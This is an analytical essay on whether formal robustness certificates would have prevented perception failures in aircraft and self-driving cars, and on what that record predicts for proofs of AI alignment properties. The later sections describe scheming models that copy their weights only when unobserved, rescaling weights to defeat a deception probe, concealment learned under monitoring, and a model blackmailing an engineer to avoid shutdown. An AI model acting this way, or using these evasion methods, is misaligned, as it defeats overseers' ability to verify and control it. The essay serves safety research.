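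The cruise-level adviser is a small network that imitates an existing algorithm, the kind of case where proofs work. Yet as far as the published description shows, Collins obtained the FAA's agreement without a proof. Weak methods can't explain that, and the most likely reason is that nobody required one. Tests were enough at level D, and a company has little reason to pay for evidence its regulator doesn't require.

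Part of the reason regulators don't require robustness certificates is that the methods for producing them are weak. EASA excludes levels A and B because accepted techniques are missing, and it intends to reconsider when they improve. Making certificates compulsory would not remove this technical obstacle, and a regulator that demanded large certified radii for camera networks today would in effect ban those networks.

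The remaining explanation is that norm certificates prove the wrong property. Even a certifier that could instantly determine whether any network is robust within any norm ball would let an applicant answer only the FAA's question about sensitivity and part of EASA's question about disturbances. The applicant would still have to show that the data represent the operational design domain, that the network is accurate on new images and that the system copes with conditions outside its domain. Those tasks make up most of what the regulators ask for. Even with such a certifier, the detector of distant gliders could not have a large certified radius.

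The choices of industrial researchers are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Researchers at Airbus and ONERA who want to verify runway detection built the tool for certifying rotated images, and an aircraft's camera will produce such rotations. Collins has concentrated on error limits for networks with few inputs. However, Kouvaros et al. checked local robustness on a Boeing object detector, as part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. This was a research project, and it doesn't show that Boeing would use the result to support an approval.

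For cameras, the most basic obstacle is probably that certification proves the wrong property, because this would remain true even if the other two obstacles were removed. For small networks with exact requirements, the lack of demand for certification is the better explanation. Both judgements rest on what regulators and a handful of companies have chosen to publish. A survey asking safety engineers which evidence they considered, and why they rejected it, would test these judgements more directly.

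## Whether certificates would have prevented recorded perception failures

Manufacturers and regulators may have been wrong to do without robustness certificates. One way to check is to examine failures on public roads and ask whether a certificate would have changed each outcome.

A certificate could have prevented a failure if the input the system got wrong lay within the certified radius of one it got right, such as the previous camera frame. It could also have helped indirectly if a run-time check had failed on the critical input and made the car slow down. Companies rarely publish the sensor data, so any judgment about a particular failure depends on the company's and investigators' descriptions of what went wrong.

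### A pedestrian detected 5.6 seconds before the crash

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had computed from its cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
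|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
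| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The sensors detected the woman early enough. But the software discarded her earlier positions every time it changed her label, so it could not predict her path across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Keeping the label stable, as certificates are meant to do, would not have been enough. Whenever the software kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to build up a history, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. A certificate for either label would have preserved that mistake. The sensor readings also changed far more than a norm ball allows. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, so it came 22 metres closer during the 1.1 seconds in which the label alternated.

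The software then responded badly to the emergency. When it recognised the danger, the car was about 22 metres from her and needed at least 27 metres to stop at the system's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had programmed the system to wait one second before responding to an emergency, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if hard braking could no longer prevent the collision. The safety driver was looking down and had been streaming a television show on a phone. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

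After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake hard even when that can only make a collision less severe. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its revised system would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### Glare, chains and closed lanes

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, relies entirely on cameras. A warning function is meant to detect when glare or dust impairs them and alert the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA has reviewed, the software did not recognise the poor visibility or gave no warning until just before impact. In some, it also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. According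 to Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the warning function might have affected three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA (2026) moved the case to a more detailed engineering analysis, it estimated that 3.2 million vehicles had the software.

Glare can hide a vehicle in part of an image, and a proof about the network cannot recover what the camera did not record. Glare also changes the image by much more than any published certified radius. A run-time check might have failed on the washed-out images and served as a warning, but it might equally have passed, because a network can label a patch of glare "clear road" with a wide margin. Someone would have to run the check on the recorded images to find out.

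Waymo's 16 collisions with chains and gates between December 2022 and December 2024, in which nobody was hurt, are harder to interpret. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to how the system detected the object or how it responded to the detection, without specifying which applied to each collision. If the network missed the chains, a large certified radius could have made detection worse. A distant chain changes only a thin line of pixels, so a network certified over a large ball may be unable to detect it, as with the distant glider.

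Closed freeway lanes became a larger problem in 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in April in which cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo says the May cases happened because the system gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

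The problem recurred after that recall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. None led to a collision or injury. Starting 11 November, California barred Waymo from its freeways because of what the state called "recurring incursions" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles.

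The Phoenix cases are the clearest recognition failures in Waymo's filings. Five of the six happened on one day, which suggests a repeatable error rather than a chance failure on one image. A robustness certificate can be valid for a prediction that is consistently wrong.

### Correct detection and the wrong response

In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. The new predictions sometimes implied that the car was blocking the bus. Because Waymo had designed the system not to obstruct priority vehicles, the car drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. A certificate that the network would keep recognising the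 bus would not have prevented these failures, because the fault was in predicting intent.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026. The car stopped, and its software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A system that rejects uncertified inputs could fail in the same way, because it also hands difficult cases to a fallback.

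In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a flooded road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This was a planning fault. Waymo responded by keeping its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

Another fault involved police directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. To handle this, a system needs to retain the last instruction, and a certificate for a single image does not give it that ability.

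In 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, and the robotaxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Robustness certificates cover small changes to an input, and a person trapped under a car differs from a side impact by much more than that. A legislative analysis for the California State Assembly lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment and testing permits for driverless cars.

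| Failure | What the system had detected | Where the fault lay | Small change from an input handled correctly? | Would a certificate have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | An object whose label kept changing | Classification, tracking, prediction and braking rules | No | Unlikely |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | A collision, misread as a side impact | Classification of the impact, then planning | No | Unlikely |
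| Tesla, glare and dust | In some crashes, no vehicle ahead | Perception and the check on the cameras | No | Only if a run-time check had warned the driver |
| Waymo, chains and gates, 2022–2024 | Unclear | Detection or response | Unknown | Unknown |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | The bus | Prediction and planning | No | No |
| Waymo, flooded road, 2026 | The water | Planning | No | No |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, April and May 2026 | Closure signs missed in Phoenix; unclear in the Bay Area | Recognition, planning or both | Unknown | Unlikely |

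The companies could settle the unknown entries by comparing each failed frame with the closest recorded frame that the network labeled correctly. They would have to use recorded frames, because an image that an ordinary network mislabels is nearly always close to some artificial image that it labels correctly. If the distance between the two frames were smaller than a radius that current methods can certify, a certificate might have helped. The public filings contain no such comparison. Both federal agencies are also investigating a case whose cause is still unknown, in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

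### Deliberate attacks on vehicles in use

None of these filings and reports attributes a failure to an attacker. Uber's test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. In the two that involved deliberate damage, a passer-by vandalised a stopped car. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This attack on vehicles in service required no knowledge of the network, and the cars had arguably perceived the scene correctly, since there was an obstacle on the bonnet.

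Researchers have published far more sophisticated attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) surveys attacks on sign recognition, vehicle detection, lidar and other parts of a driving system. It lists 50 classical attack methods and marks only two as physical. The list concentrates on digital attacks, in which the attacker directly changes the numbers that enter the network, something a person standing beside a road can't do. Researchers carried out the physical attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems as tests.

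The small number of recorded attacks does not necessarily mean that the risk is low. Investigators would have to look for a subtle attack to find it, and company records may be incomplete even for ordinary crashes. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes in poor visibility. If an altered sign made a car brake unnecessarily, the incident would probably never appear in a public database.

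Past frequency is also a poor guide to future attacks because attackers, unlike the causes of accidents, choose their moment and repeat whatever works. Cars in a fleet largely share the same software, so an object that fools one may fool thousands. The fleets have also grown quickly, which makes them more attractive targets. Waymo's recall for chains and gates covered 1,212 vehicles running software from before November 2024, about a quarter of the number it recalled two years later.

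Because no attacks are known, nobody can yet point to harm on the road that a certificate would have prevented, so any protection certificates offer against attackers is still a precaution.

### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Rivers reports Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Such comparisons now draw on a large mileage, as NHTSA put Waymo's total at more than 100 million miles in July 2025, growing by about two million a week. At that rate it would have reached about 240 million by the end of November 2026, and the true figure is probably higher because the fleet has grown.

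In a study published in 2025, Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving on ordinary streets in the same cities. They found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. This is much better evidence than a comparison with the national average, because crash rates differ greatly between city streets and country roads.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers still calls for caution, because the company is judging its own product. The comparison group includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, and a sober person in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo can also withdraw its cars from conditions they handle badly, as it did with flood-prone roads and freeways. This is a sensible way to prevent crashes, but a fair comparison has to leave out human crashes in those conditions too.

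The mileage is also too small to support strong conclusions about deaths. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so about three would be expected in 240 million miles of human driving. Even if a driverless fleet had none over that distance, the 95% upper limit on its death rate would be 3 divided by 240 million, or 1.25 per 100 million miles, which is about the human average.

Crash rates also leave out most of the failures in Waymo's recent recalls, because cars that passed school buses or entered closed lanes usually did not hit anything. A fair comparison would also count human violations. In the Austin case, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the filing does not include the rate.

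In these filings and reports, Waymo never credits certificates for its safety record. In the school-bus filing, it emphasises that the full set of sensors for detecting and avoiding vulnerable road users kept working while the cars passed the buses. Its recall remedies are software updates and limits on where and when the cars may drive.

### What a controlled test would require

Neither the failures nor the lower crash rates come from a controlled test of certification. As far as people outside the companies know, all the failed systems were uncertified. Their failures can show which faults certificates would need to address, but not how a certified system would have performed. The lower crash rates come from fleets that differ from human-driven cars in sensors, maps, software and operating limits, so nobody can attribute part of the improvement to any one component.

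A direct test would compare two fleets that differ only in whether their perception networks are certified. Suppose the uncertified fleet has one serious crash per 50 million miles, and certification would prevent a fifth of them. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the uncertified fleet would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 0.8) / 0.2² ≈ 350

serious crashes. That is 17.5 billion miles, and the certified fleet would have to drive as far. At two million miles a week, each fleet would need about 170 years.

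Counting a more frequent event would shorten the test, but the result could still be hard to interpret. Waymo traced its school-bus failures to one software release and finished updating the fleet in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. If engineers can't easily tell whether a targeted repair has fixed a known fault, they will find a small improvement from certification even harder to detect.

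Replaying recorded drives would be more practical. Developers could run the same sensor data through a certified network and an ordinary one, connect each to the same tracker and planner, and count missed objects and late braking. Because both networks would process the same drives, differences in weather and traffic would not affect the comparison. The method works only until the two versions act differently. If one brakes earlier, for example, the recorded images no longer match what its cameras would have seen, and the developers need a simulator to generate the rest of the drive.

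## What the record predicts for checkable stand-ins for alignment properties

Developers can score a replayed drive because a person can look at each frame and say whether it contains a pedestrian. Some researchers hope to prove properties that are much harder to label, such as that a language model is honest or that it is not scheming (behaving well when observed while pursuing hidden aims). Researchers call these alignment properties because they concern whether a system does what people intend.

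People can recognise clear cases of honesty, just as they can recognise clear images of pedestrians, but they have no formula that covers every case of either. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes the same difficulty with harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require that a model never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would take a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. Checking honesty would take the same thing, since a false statement may be a sincere mistake.

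Anyone who wants a proof therefore has to choose a precisely defined proxy, much as researchers chose the norm ball for images.

### Three proxies and the models that defeat them

One candidate is that a model's answer should survive rewording. Write f(x) for the answer to question x. The property is

f(T(x)) = f(x) for every rewording T on a fixed list.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that language models often change their answers even when a question is rephrased naturally. If ten words in a question each have five acceptable choices, the question has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, versions. A proof would establish that the model gives the same answer to all of them.

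But suppose a model that manages files has deleted a log and answers "no" to every version of "Did you delete the log?" The model satisfies the property perfectly, but its answer is false. It is like a smoothed classifier that always predicts the same class.

In practice, too, a system's answers can change without its accuracy changing. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about tissue slides. Rewording changed 8–23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy, so wrong answers must have become right about as often as right ones became wrong. A clinic would still want stable answers, but they wouldn't necessarily be correct.

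Somebody also has to decide which rewordings keep the meaning. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), one language model writes the rewordings and a language-model judge filters them, which is open to the earlier objection that nobody can specify sameness of meaning. People can avoid this by approving every rewording themselves, but 9.8 million versions are too many to review by hand.

Another candidate concerns tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model that detects an evaluation may change its behaviour, which would undermine the evidence that developers use to argue that a model is safe. Let p(test) be the share of test inputs on which a model takes some forbidden action, and p(use) the share in real use. The property is

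|p(test) − p(use)| ≤ δ.

If tests find a rate of 0.1% and δ is 0.2 percentage points, the rate in use is at most 0.3%. Such a bound would be more valuable than consistency because it connects the rate developers can measure to the rate they want to know.

A model can satisfy the bound and still scheme if it waits for rare opportunities. Suppose one real conversation in a million offers an unmonitored chance to copy the model's own weights, and the model takes every such chance but never copies them in tests. Its rates of copying in tests and in real conversations differ by 0.0001 percentage points, far less than the bound allows. At 10 million conversations a day, the model would copy itself ten times a day.

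A developer could instead compare pairs of inputs that are identical except for signs that the model is being tested. Such pairs may not exist for the most dangerous behaviour, because the task itself could reveal the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks for which models are probably not yet used.

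Researchers have measured the difference between tests and real use but have not yet proved a limit on it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed signs of test awareness in simulated deployments at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, much closer than in traditional evaluations. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so in ordinary traffic, but cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

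There is evidence that language models internally represent whether a prompt comes from a test or from deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal values, on each of six models. Given one test prompt and one deployment prompt, the best probe for each model ranked the test prompt higher more than 70% of the time. A model can represent this difference without it affecting its behavior, but *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes research in which removing explicit reasoning about being tested could increase covert actions.

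A similar probe suggests the last candidate. Researchers could train one to separate honest from deceptive statements and then prove that its reading stays low:

w·h(x) ≤ τ for every input x in a stated set,

where h(x) is the list of internal values, w the probe's weights and τ the threshold. The proof would establish a limit on the reading. That the reading has anything to do with deception would still be a correlation, measured on whatever examples the researchers had labelled.

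A network that defeats this property is easy to construct. For example, the probe might read a single value after a ReLU, and that value might reach 8 when the model deceives. If we divide everything that feeds into the value by 100 and multiply the weights that lead out of it by 100, the network's outputs don't change, but the reading falls to 0.08, below a threshold of 1. Tobler and colleagues fooled an image certifier by rescaling weights in much the same way. A probe that compared the value with its neighbours would detect this rescaling, but it would miss a model that stored the same information elsewhere.

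This could also happen without deliberate tampering. Training that penalises high readings rewards any change that lowers them, whether the model deceives less or encodes deception differently. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a parallel case in which training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning can encourage concealment.

Researchers can prove facts about a model's internal quantities over small regions of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that an attention mechanism found at one input persists for every input in a neighbourhood around it. This kind of proof could show that a finding about a probe isn't an accident of one prompt, but it wouldn't show that researchers have interpreted the finding correctly.

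### The debate over guaranteed safety

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the most ambitious case for proof. They argue that people who want to be sure a highly capable AI never lies should demand a proof and refuse to run any version without one. Their plan relies on proofs being easy to check even when they are very hard to find, so a small, trusted checker can reject a faulty proof from a system far more capable than its designers.

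They expect the finished systems to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify easily. AI would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would turn them into code with a proof attached. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* gives a toy example in which researchers extracted a Python program from a network that had learned to add, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. This avoids having to certify a large network. The approach works for addition because everyone agrees on the right answer, but rewriting a chatbot as code wouldn't supply a definition of lying.

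Dalrymple and colleagues, including Christian Szegedy, who did early work on adversarial examples, propose a more general framework. A guaranteed safe system has a world model, which describes mathematically how its outputs affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides a proof or a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier can check each output before it takes effect, so nobody has to understand the network that produced it.

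The guarantee depends on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that it proves safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. One proposal is to approve a system for a limited time and move it to a safe mode if nobody verifies it again before the approval expires.

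They also accept that proxies for harm can fail once a system optimises for them (Goodhart's law). One of their remedies is to specify safety for the whole system, since engineers can define a collision even if they can't define correct object detection. For the taxiing aircraft, an exact system-level requirement solved the specification problem but moved the uncertainty into the world model, which relied on camera errors measured on test images.

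*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) also uses self-driving cars as an example. Companies have spent heavily on them and lives depend on them, yet none comes with a proof that it won't crash. The paper's other example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check its onboard software for bugs, but bugs account for only about a fifth of the failure risk on Mars missions, and the tool guaranteed nothing about the landing. To guarantee that a chatbot never misinforms anyone, developers would have to model everyone who might read its answers. A customer would also need to know that the system they were connected to was the one the proof covered.

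Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) argues that a world model doesn't have to be precise and can instead be deliberately cautious, for instance by predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This is a good reply to Dickson's demand for complete simulations of human bodies. But bound propagation uses the same idea, and its cautious ranges often grow too wide to prove anything. A cautious model of human conversation could easily have to allow for almost any reaction.

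Ammann largely agrees with Dickson about chatbots. Natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. The approach is meant to contain an advanced system, not shape its goals, while people use its outputs in areas they understand well, such as electrical grids. Commenting on Ammann's reply, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite narrow domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that guarantees are needed. The objection is strong against a promise that an AI will never lie, but weaker against containment, which could reduce some of the general danger without defining honesty.

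Two theoretical papers question whether a guarantee would last. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that verifying a fixed policy against a fixed model does not establish what the system will settle into as it keeps interacting with its environment. *The Specification Trap* (2025) attributes the problem to the fixed specification itself, though it accepts that specifications are useful. Both concerns matter most for systems that keep learning, whereas EASA currently accepts only aircraft networks that stop learning before use.

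### Can understanding a network make proofs shorter?

If researchers knew how a network worked, they might not need to check so many cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this on 151 tiny transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Each transformer receives four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. There are only 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This brute-force proof establishes an average accuracy of 99.9% and takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

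The researchers then worked out the algorithm. The transformer's attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, and copies whichever number gets the most weight. If the inputs are 20, 20, 20 and 21, the 21 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53%, of the weight. If the 21 is replaced with 23, the 23 gets about 93%.

Knowing this, they could write a proof that checks only simplified inputs, each made up of the largest number, the final number and at most one other. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. A proof that relies more on the explanation takes about 2²¹ operations but guarantees only 70.2%.

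The guarantee weakens because the explanation leaves out small parts of the network that look like noise. These parts hardly affect the answer, but a proof that doesn't track them has to allow for their worst possible combination. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting errors compound from one component to the next, as they do in bound propagation.

Unlike a certificate around one photograph, these proofs cover every input, but they need an exact definition of the right answer. Researchers have since produced compact proofs for networks that do modular addition and related group operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing the proofs by hand as the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models.

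For full-size language models, researchers have turned to other guarantees. According to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), these cover a filter around the model, a distribution of prompts, a set of tests or a record of actions, rather than the network's own worst-case behaviour.

### Five predictions

The history of perception certificates suggests what to expect from proofs of alignment proxies through 2029. Each prediction could turn out to be wrong, and we can say in advance what would show this.

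Proofs about the behaviour of large language models will cover narrow sets of inputs. Existing image certificates cover only very small changes to an image, and the transformers in the verification competition are tiny. A sound proof that some proxy holds for a widely used language model in every conversation of up to 10,000 words would refute this prediction.

Proofs will keep getting faster to produce, but certified models will remain less capable than ordinary ones. Super-DeepG is far faster than its predecessor at certifying rotated images, but LipNeXt is still much less accurate than ordinary classifiers. This prediction would be wrong if a developer certified a language model against the rewordings that users actually type, and the model performed as well on general tasks as an uncertified one trained with the same data and computing power.

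Some published certificates will be false for the deployed program. Tobler and colleagues got faulty code to certify a network even though attacks easily fooled it. Companies commonly run language models in 16-bit or lower-precision arithmetic, and Murray's corrected certifier certified nothing at 16 bits. This prediction would look too pessimistic if independent teams attacked the deployed versions of ten certified language models for a year and found no false certificate.

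Training a model to pass a check will improve its results on the check more than the behaviour people care about. On video, norm-robust networks gave steadier but less accurate answers. A similar result now exists for alignment, although it comes from ordinary tests, not proofs.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three such tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the responses also explained the ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with a larger set of these responses. But training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits,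 so a low test score no longer meant that the model would behave well elsewhere.

Other training did carry over. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. This matched the improvement from a set of test-like dilemmas 28 times as large, and the resulting model did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. So the prediction applies to training that rewards only the checked property, as certified training does in its basic form. The prediction would be wrong if models trained to satisfy a certified rewording or probe property also deceived much less in audits whose designers knew nothing about that training.

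Finally, few developers will rely on such proofs unless a regulator or customer requires them. Collins apparently needed no proof for its cruise-level adviser, although the network was small enough to make one feasible. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that run-time monitoring was the only approach with demonstrated use in production. Dalrymple and colleagues hope adoption will get easier as developers reuse specifications and tools, which would spread the cost over many systems. Tegmark would make it illegal to build human-level AI without quantitative safety bounds. The prediction would be weakened if two leading developers voluntarily held back a model because it had failed a formal proof.

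A change of plan at ARIA, a British government research agency, fits this pattern. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with the hope of building a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verified gatekeepers. In May 2026, Ammann reported in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely and that the programme would focus first on cybersecurity.

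### Where the comparison with cameras breaks down

Formal proofs are getting much easier to produce. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes how the leading AI models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in writing them. People don't have to trust the AI, because a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. This progress might remove the need to write compact proofs by hand, and it makes the slowness of past certifiers a poor guide to the speed of future ones. But if a network does change its answer within the stated region, no prover can certify it, because the theorem is false.

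Better provers don't write the specification either. Dickson expected AI to help with proving long before it helped much with modelling and specification, and the evidence so far supports this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that when AI translates plain-language requirements into formal ones, the results are usually well formed but often mean the wrong thing. Even a perfect proof of a mistranslated requirement would give false assurance. Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions as proof becomes automatic, and the ARIA programme funds tools that help people inspect them. AI can also help with inspection by suggesting cases that a draft specification gets wrong.

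The specification gap is also more dangerous when the system can search for it. Fog doesn't look for images that a certificate leaves out. Suppose a safety check wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. A system that proposes a single plan at random has a 0.01% chance of getting a harmful one through. Now suppose the system generates 10,000 independent plans and picks the approved one that best serves its goal, and that the harmful plans happen to score highest. The chance that it picks a harmful plan is

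1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%.

A capable model with the wrong goals would be more like the attackers Gilmer and colleagues described than like weather, because it could also choose to act outside the certified set.

Honesty also lacks the ready labels that made certified accuracy possible. To label a model's statement as a lie, researchers would need to know what the model believed. They can instruct a model to lie and record the result, but a model that lies on instruction may differ internally from one that lies without being told to. A developer could therefore report what share of a model's answers are provably consistent, but could not do the same for honesty.

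Proof is more practical for an AI that proposes a computer program or a maintenance schedule for a power station than for a moving car, because a verifier can often take an hour to check the AI's output before anyone uses it.

### Limits on what the model can reach

Some useful properties need no proxy because people can state them exactly, as they could state the minimum distance between aircraft for ACAS Xu. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials. For an AI system, a similar requirement might be that the surrounding software sends a file outside the company only after an authorised person has approved it:

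for every output y of the model, sent(y) implies approved(y).

The proof covers the software that handles the model's outputs and assumes the model could output anything. It holds whether the model is honest or scheming, so nobody has to analyse billions of weights. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* (2026) explains that confining software to its specification removes whole classes of flaws, whereas patching fixes them one at a time. DARPA's earlier HACMS programme put formally verified software on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and the verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers.

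Such proofs used to take enormous effort, and AI provers could help most by reducing it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple proposes a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control as a first demonstration. Dalrymple adds that a proof checker will be harder for a code-writing AI to cheat than a set of tests, because the proof has to cover every case.

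Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes verified software but says it can't replace other work on AI safety. A verified access limit doesn't change whether the model is honest, and it depends on the hardware behaving as the proof assumes and on the people who give approval. If a model persuades an authorised employee that a harmful file is safe, the software will send the file as specified.
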